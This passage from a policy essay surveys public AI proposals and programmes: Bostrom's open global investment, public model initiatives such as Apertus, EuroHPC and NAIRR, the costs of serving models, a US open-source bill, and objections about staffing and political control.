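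A half-share for Americans would also leave out most of the world. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), Bostrom proposes letting private companies build advanced AI under rules set by a government, and making their shares available to investors everywhere. He compares this with an American project modelled on the Manhattan Project, and with international bodies modelled on CERN or on Intelsat, which governments created to share communications satellites. The international bodies might distribute power more fairly if they worked. But governments would have to agree on them, fund them and attract the staff, perhaps in a few years, whereas companies, stock markets and property rights already exist. Foreigners with a stake in the leading company would also have less reason to race against it or sabotage it.

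Bostrom presents this as better than the realistic alternatives, though not ideal. Its fairness depends on who has savings to invest. The richest tenth of American households own nearly nine-tenths of the shares held by American households, and most people in poor countries own none. Governments could buy shares for their citizens, but the poorest governments have the least to spend. The country where the company is based could still tax, regulate or seize it.

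Anthropic's listing partly tests the idea, because people in many countries can now buy its shares while its founders and trustees keep control. If the US government repeated its June 2026 order, a German pensioner would keep her Anthropic shares, but the hospital treating her would lose access to Claude Fable.

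## Building publicly funded models and computing

Public AI means publicly funded models, data and compute that are open to everyone and answerable to the public. If a German public body ran a German hospital's AI model on its own machines, an American official could not cut off the model with a letter. Public AI doesn't rely on a company's goodwill, but it needs continued government funding and institutions that can run a service people want to use.

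### How the proposals differ

Supporters disagree about how much the public has to own. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a research programme at Vanderbilt University, wants the most public ownership. Its 2024 paper, *The National Security Case for Public AI*, defines public AI as the US government owning and running some computing, data and model development, and regulating private AI companies like public utilities (quoted in Lockwood, *A critique of the call for public AI*). The paper compares these companies to railways. A railway that owned a coal company could refuse to carry its competitors' coal, so the two businesses had to be separate. Similarly, the government could stop one company from making chips, renting out computing and developing models all at once.

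*White Paper on Public AI* (Sieker, Tarkowski and colleagues, 2025), written for the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung with the think tank Open Future, calls for one fully open "capstone model" at the state of the art, smaller specialised models alongside it, and public compute for fully open projects. It advises governments against trying to own every layer of the AI stack. It also proposes judging projects on a "gradient of publicness", based on who can use them, what they are for and who controls them. By that test, a data centre that taxpayers built isn't very public if it rents most of its time to one company.

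The Public AI Network, a group of researchers and technologists, focuses more on what happens after training. Four of its members co-wrote *Position* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2026), which sets out four principles. Public money should pay for running and improving models as well as training them. Everyone should be able to build on competitive models. Institutions that answer to the public should host these models. Private companies should make commitments on openness, safety and community control.

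Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, gives the state a smaller role. In a 2024 paper, it counts work by non-profits, volunteers and even companies as public AI if the results are public goods and serve the public. Its Common Voice project, for example, collects speech recordings from volunteers and lets anyone train models on them.

The security specialist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argue for a "public option", a publicly built model that competes with private ones. Private companies would then have to offer something better than a model from a democratically controlled developer.

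| Proposal | What it would build first | Who would run it |
|---|---|---|
| Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator | Publicly owned computing, data and models | The US government |
| Bertelsmann and Open Future | A fully open model near the frontier, and compute to train it | Public bodies working with open-source developers |
| Public AI Network | Services that run and improve open models for everyone | Governments, universities, national laboratories and non-profits |
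| Mozilla | Shared data, tools and models | Mainly non-profits and volunteers |
| Schneier and Sanders | A public competitor to the companies' models | A publicly funded developer under democratic oversight |

All of these would give people something to use, whereas public ownership of company shares might give them only money. But they involve very different spending. A government that wants its own supply of AI would start with the capstone model. One that wants poorer people to have a good chatbot next year would do better to download an existing model and pay to run it.

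If the capstone model were near the frontier, its public developer would have to test it for marginal risk like any other, and might have to keep it closed.

### Why open weights are not enough

Tan and colleagues contrast large AI models with typical open-source software. Someone with an ordinary laptop can run an open-source program, repair it and share the improved version, and hosting the files costs very little. A large AI model costs money at every stage, including training it, running it, and adapting it to follow instructions or use tools. Adapting it takes more compute and a lot of human feedback.

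They compare this to a library whose books are free but whose catalogue is so large that nobody can find anything without hiring a private guide. The books are still public goods, but only people who can pay for a guide benefit much from them.

Closed developers also benefit from user feedback. When millions of people use one company's chatbot, the company sees where it fails and which answers users prefer. An open model may have just as many users, but they are spread over dozens of hosts that don't share what they learn. Tan and colleagues are especially worried about programming tools. Volunteers who write open-source software increasingly use closed AI systems, and their corrections can help the companies behind those tools, so they may be improving competitors to the open models they would prefer to support.

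Private sponsors can also withdraw their support. Tan and colleagues cite Alibaba's decision to end free access to its Qwen Code tool in April 2026. Meta has changed its position on open weights more than once. A government planning ten years ahead therefore can't rely on such sponsors.

Their figures for monthly downloads from Hugging Face in January 2026 show how much people rely on private sponsors. Meta's smallest Llama 3.1 model had 6 million downloads, compared with 900,000 for the non-profit EleutherAI's Pythia and 170,000 for the smaller OLMo 3. CLAP, a model that connects sounds with text, had 14 million. The non-profit LAION built it with the help of public supercomputers, which is evidence that public compute can support a widely used model. But CLAP is a specialised tool, so it is only weak evidence that the same approach would produce a good general chatbot.

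Private hosts already offer open models at close to what it costs to run them, and if one host closes, its customers can move to another that runs the same weights. Somebody must pay to run these models, but it doesn't have to be taxpayers. The case for public money is stronger for people who can't afford even the low price, for languages with too few speakers to interest a company, and for maintaining a model after its developer has lost interest.

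Two small projects already try to fill these gaps. The Public AI Inference Utility, a non-profit, pools donated compute from several countries and offers free use of public models, though its donors can withdraw their help just as a company can. The US National Deep Inference Fabric lets researchers study the insides of open models remotely, so they don't need their own hardware.

### What a free service would cost

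As an illustration, suppose 10 million people each make ten requests a day, each request uses 1,000 tokens, and running the model costs $1 per million tokens.

10,000,000 × 10 × 1,000 = 100 billion tokens a day

At $1 per million tokens, those 100 billion tokens would cost $100,000 a day. That is $36.5 million a year, or $3.65 per user, before training and staff. The total is less than a tenth of the $500 million training bill in the earlier example, so it is much cheaper for a government to run somebody else's model than to train its own.

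The answer depends heavily on how people use the service. An AI agent working on a programming task for hours can use a million tokens in a day, a hundred times as many as the chatbot user in the example.

| Users | Tokens per person per day | Price per million tokens | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 10,000 | $0.28 | $10 million |
| 10 million | 10,000 | $1 | $36.5 million |
| 340 million, about the US population | 10,000 | $1 | $1.24 billion |
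| 10 million | 1 million | $1 | $3.65 billion |
| 340 million | 1 million | $1 | $124 billion |

A small country can afford to provide a free chatbot, but free agents for everyone in a large country would be among its government's biggest expenses. A public service would therefore need limits on use, and somebody would have to decide whether a student, a clinic or a start-up gets more. Critics complain when Anthropic makes these same decisions, but voters could at least replace the people responsible for a public service.

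The $1 price also depends on keeping the computers busy. A commercial host can sell idle time at night to customers elsewhere. If a public service bought its own GPUs and used only a third of their capacity, each token would cost roughly three times as much. Renting GPUs would avoid this but leave the service dependent on a cloud company.

The four largest spenders planned to invest $725 billion in 2026, according to *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). At that rate, they would spend $36.5 million in about 26 minutes. The comparison is a little unfair, since their money buys buildings and chips that will last for years and serve many businesses, but it helps show why the proposals differ so much in difficulty. A government can easily afford to serve an existing model to 10 million people, but matching the companies' capacity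 to build the next one would take a sizeable part of a large country's budget.

### Switzerland's public model

Two Swiss federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the national supercomputing centre, CSCS, released the language model Apertus in September 2025, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. According to the Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus*, the team published the training data, code, weights and methods, used text in more than 1,000 languages, and respected website owners' requests to leave their content out. The board that oversees the universities set aside about 20 million Swiss francs for the wider programme from 2025 to 2028, in addition to computing time on Alps, the public supercomputer in Lugano.

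Version 1.5 followed in July 2026. It can also work with images and sound, and it can take in 262,144 tokens at once, four times as many as before. IT Magazine's *Apertus 1.5* reports that Phoeniqs, a company that hosts the model, considers it the first version suitable for building AI agents because of its improved reasoning and use of tools.

The best-documented users have reason to keep their material away from American companies. DCOD's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that the canton of Ticino uses the model to translate sensitive government documents. Bajour, an online newspaper in Basel, runs it in its own newsroom to help write a daily newsletter and to search the cantonal parliament's debates for politicians who have changed positions. Medical researchers have built a specialised model on top of it.

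Apertus passed four million downloads in its first year, but weaknesses on key tasks still limit how well it competes, as Ibrahim (2026) reports in *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* Meta's smallest Llama 3.1 had more downloads than that in a single month. The Swiss AI Initiative claims that Apertus is competitive with the best open models of the same size, which may well be true, but users can also choose larger ones. DeepSeek V4 is also free to download, and its larger version has about 23 times as many parameters as the larger Apertus.

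Imanol Schlag, who co-leads the project, said at a conference in Zurich that he was building it anyway because access to foreign AI isn't guaranteed and governments have already blocked models for political reasons. Blick's *Apertus 2.0* connects this with the loss of Claude models in June. Ticino could also avoid that risk by downloading DeepSeek's weights, but it couldn't inspect the training data and would depend on a Chinese company for the next version. A model that is good enough and whose makers answer to Swiss institutions may be the better choice for translating documents, but probably not for finding flaws in a hospital's software before criminals do.

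The Apertus team is trying to fix its shortage of feedback. Since September 2026, users of Lumo, an AI assistant from the Swiss privacy company Proton, have been able to choose Apertus. Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026) reports that the researchers receive feedback volunteered by users. Lumo shares chats only if users explicitly agree, and it removes their identities first. This is fairer to users than collecting everything by default, but it will produce far less data than ChatGPT collects, and people who choose a privacy company's assistant may not be typical.

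More than ten providers now host Apertus, including the telecoms company Swisscom, so its public owners don't have to run it for everyone themselves. Version 2.0 is in training and should appear in early 2027. Schlag said it is the largest model the team can train on its own infrastructure. To train a much larger one, the team would need a bigger supercomputer or help from other countries.

### Europe's supercomputers and gigafactories

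The EU and its member states buy supercomputers together through a body called EuroHPC. By July 2026 it had 12 supercomputers and was setting up 19 "AI factories", which offer both computing and advice, according to Mittelstand Cafe's *KI-Gigafabriken* (2026). Another 13 branch sites help start-ups and small companies for free.

This has given European researchers plenty of models but no leading one. Tan and colleagues point out that separate teams used public computing to train models for French, Finnish, Swedish, Italian and Norwegian, which left no single project with enough compute to reach the frontier. Those models were still useful. Swedish researchers, for example, built theirs because ChatGPT was poor at Swedish. But people who use AI for legal or medical work want a system that is good at the work as well as the language.

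OpenEuroLLM, a consortium of 20 European institutions, is meant to bring these efforts together. It has more than 10 million GPU-hours on four public supercomputers, equivalent to running 10,000 GPUs for about six weeks. Renting 10 million GPU-hours would cost $25 million at an assumed price of $2.50 an hour. Tan and colleagues, some of whom work on European public models, call the quality of OpenEuroLLM's models so far "unremarkable" next to Qwen, DeepSeek and other leading open model families.

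The EU wants to address the shortage with AI gigafactories, which are much larger data centres. Germany's research ministry expects each one to have over 100,000 AI processors. If these were comparable to the chips in today's supercomputers, one gigafactory could provide OpenEuroLLM's 10 million processor hours in about four days.

Construction has not started on any of the EU's planned AI gigafactories. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced the plan in February 2025. Bidding opened on 30 July 2026 (Euronews, *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies*, 2026). The EU had raised the number of sites to seven after strong interest the year before (Telecompaper, *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories*).

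The deadline for bids then moved from 12 November to 3 December and later to 4 February 2027, according to Lupa.cz's *Sliby vs. realita*. El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* gives a deadline of 30 December for the part of the tender Spain is competing in. EuroHPC wants sites to open within 18 months of selection. Even if it chooses the winners early in 2027, the first sites would probably open in the second half of 2028.

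The announced budget is €30 billion, about a twentieth of what the four American companies planned to spend in 2026 alone. Up to €10 billion would come from the EU and national governments, and the rest from private investors. Stan (2026) reports in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* that only about €1 billion had been committed when bidding opened. Most of the EU's share depends on its 2028 to 2034 budget, which politicians haven't yet agreed on.

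Bidders are losing interest, according to Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill*, which relays another outlet's interviews with participants. The participants doubt that enough European companies want to rent computing to train their own models. The tender requires sites to split capacity equally between training models and running them, but industry experts put demand at about 30% training and 70% running. This fits Tan and colleagues' complaint that public programmes focus too much on training.

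The participants also say the public contribution is smaller than it looks. The Commission promised to cover 34% of costs, but only for the AI chips. If chips made up 60% of a site's cost, for example, the public would pay about 20% of the total.

The gigafactories would be less public than a supercomputer that EuroHPC owns. Companies will build and part-own them, while EuroHPC and 18 member states buy computing time in advance. That spares taxpayers some of the risk, but the public gets only the access it pays for. The chips will also be American, as the Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm. A US export order could therefore delay a programme meant to make Europe less dependent.

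### Public computing in the United States

The National AI Research Resource, or NAIRR, gives American researchers access to computing, data and models. The National Science Foundation started it as a pilot in January 2024 with other federal agencies and companies including Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. It has supported hundreds of projects that university budgets couldn't have covered.

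The pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) is much smaller than its designers intended. In 2023 a federal task force estimated that a full version would need $2.6 billion over six years. At their 2026 rate, the four largest technology companies together would spend that much in about a day and a half. The pilot relies partly on donations from companies. It is also for research and teaching, so a clinic or small business that wants an AI service can't simply sign up. Members of Congress introduced the CREATE AI Act, which would make NAIRR permanent, in 2023 and again in 2025.

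California's CalCompute is at an even earlier stage. Legislators first proposed this public computing cluster in 2024, in an AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. It returned in SB 53, which he signed in September 2025. The law provides for a group of academics, officials and other experts to plan the cluster, preferably housed at the University of California, and report by 1 January 2027. Even the planning depends on the legislature funding it, and a good plan could still fail to get funding. CalCompute has no capacity or users to compare with the other programmes.

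| Programme | What people can use now | What it has failed to do |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus | A fully open model, from over ten hosts or as a download | Match the best open models |
| EuroHPC | Twelve supercomputers and free support for small companies | Produce a leading model or start building a gigafactory |
| NAIRR | Computing, data and models for researchers | Secure funding on the scale its designers recommended, or serve the general public |
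| CalCompute | Nothing yet | Get beyond planning |

Governments could also open more of the data they already hold. The House Science Committee voted 29 to 0 for a bill directing the government's standards agency to write voluntary guidelines on preparing federal datasets for AI training. But bills often stall after committee approval. Saxena found that none of the eleven AI bills the committee cleared in summer 2026 had reached the House floor by mid-September. Jay Obernolte, one of their main sponsors, called the process "frustratingly slow".

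### The Open-Source AI Leadership Act

Congress is also considering a bill to promote American open models. Gabe Evans, a Republican congressman from Colorado, introduced the Open-Source AI Leadership Act on 27 August 2026 as H.R. 10152. It passed a House subcommittee five days later, according to his office (*Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee*, 2026).

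The bill would require the Commerce Department to find out what keeps people from adopting American open models and to work with companies to remove those barriers. The department would also assess foreign adversaries' models for risks to personal data, security and accuracy, including censorship. It would then publish how those models compare with American alternatives in cost, performance and use.

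Buyers would benefit from an official comparison, since much of the current evidence comes from companies with products to sell. But Evans's announcement mentions no money for training models or running them. The bill would help companies such as Meta and Nvidia find more users for models they have already decided to publish, but it wouldn't stop them from keeping their next model closed. The national programme that the House committees proposed in November would go further. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, expects American companies to keep choosing Chinese models until they have a good domestic alternative.

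The bill also defines an American model as one that US persons develop and release. The definition excludes any model that a covered nation, or a company it controls, developed or made available. Perplexity's uncensored version of DeepSeek R1 is hard to classify because a Chinese company did most of the development.

Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, accuses the bill of "blatant double standards" for promoting American open models while publicising the risks of foreign ones. It has a point, since a department with a duty to promote American models may not compare them neutrally with foreign ones. The department could address this by publishing its test methods so that others can repeat the tests, and by testing American models for the same faults.

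The newspaper also wrote that "Congress" had advanced the bill, though only a subcommittee had. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10152 (119th)* (2026) lists the bill as still in committee. If the House and Senate don't pass it before January 2027, when the new Congress meets with Democrats in control of both chambers, its supporters will have to start again. Lau and colleagues report that Democratic leaders haven't decided how to organise their work on AI.

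### Objections and replies

Lockwood, who has worked on government supercomputers and in the AI industry, thinks staffing is the biggest obstacle. He disputes the Vanderbilt paper's prediction that a "more affordable mission-driven staff" would build public AI, saying that no such people exist at the level required. He argues that money alone wouldn't keep people with the necessary skills, because they also want a clear mission and colleagues who support ambitious work, and private companies will keep making them offers.

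The objection is strongest against plans to build everything inside government. Universities employ the people who built Apertus, and some researchers accept lower pay so that they can publish. A service that only runs existing models needs good engineers, but not the few people who know how to train a frontier model. Training the capstone model does require them, and no public programme has yet shown that it can attract enough.

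Lockwood also objects that the Vanderbilt paper treats private companies as opponents. US government laboratories already build leading supercomputers with contractors, and much of the software for training AI is open source. He argues that most of the money for a full public stack would go toward copying infrastructure that companies have already built, and very little toward the applications people need.

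Many supporters of public AI would agree with him about partnership. Sieker and colleagues reject full public ownership of the stack, and Tan and colleagues want governments to redirect some of the money they already spend on AI products. But working with companies makes governments partly dependent on them again. If a government rents computing from the companies it is supposed to compete with, they can raise the price or give their own models priority unless the contract prevents it.

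Jeremy Nighohossian, an economist at the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, expects a government model to be "obsolete before it was finished". His Washington Examiner article, *The government has no business in AI* (2026), answers the columnist Ezra Klein's call for a public option. He cites the failed launch of Healthcare.gov, the US health-insurance website, and the billions that the tax authority needed to update its old computer systems. He also says politicians would fight over where to put the data centres and impose expensive conditions, such as using only union workers.

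Tan and colleagues reply that public institutions also produced GPS, the internet and the Hubble Space Telescope, but these are weak comparisons because no private company was selling a better version at the time. The Human Genome Project kept up with a private competitor, but its funders paid for most of the work in the field. A better reply is that a public service can replace its model whenever someone publishes a better one, so it would usually be months behind the leaders instead of years. Nighohossian's warning applies much better to the gigafactories, since the EU is still collecting bids for them almost two years after the announcement.

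Some critics would rather leave access to the market, since companies already give chatbots away and compete hard for users. Lockwood asks how anyone can complain of "little competition" in one of the fiercest races in the history of private industry. Tan and colleagues answer that free access doesn't give the public control, and that a company can withdraw it. To people who prefer regulation, they reply that it can forbid harmful behaviour but can't make anyone build a model for a language with few speakers. Competition is also a reason to start small. If companies keep offering good free services, a government that bought a large data centre would have wasted its money, while one that rented computing for a year could stop when the year ended.

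Political control is the objection that worries me most. Somebody has to choose which sources a model relies on and how it answers disputed questions. Nighohossian suggests that a government model might give more weight to the *Wall Street Journal* or the *New York Times* depending on who was in power, and points to how far President Trump has extended his influence over federal agencies. A state service would also receive people's questions about their health, marriages and politics. Officials could search these records for critics, or quietly limit what the service tells them.

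An independent board with fixed terms and its own funding could help, as could a ban on storing conversations, but a determined government might undo either. Open weights and data offer more durable protection, because outsiders can compare versions, look for changes that favour the people in power, and keep running an older copy. The Swiss arrangement spreads control further, since universities train Apertus and more than ten providers host it. If a future Swiss government ordered the universities to slant the next version, Bajour could keep using the version already on its own machines.
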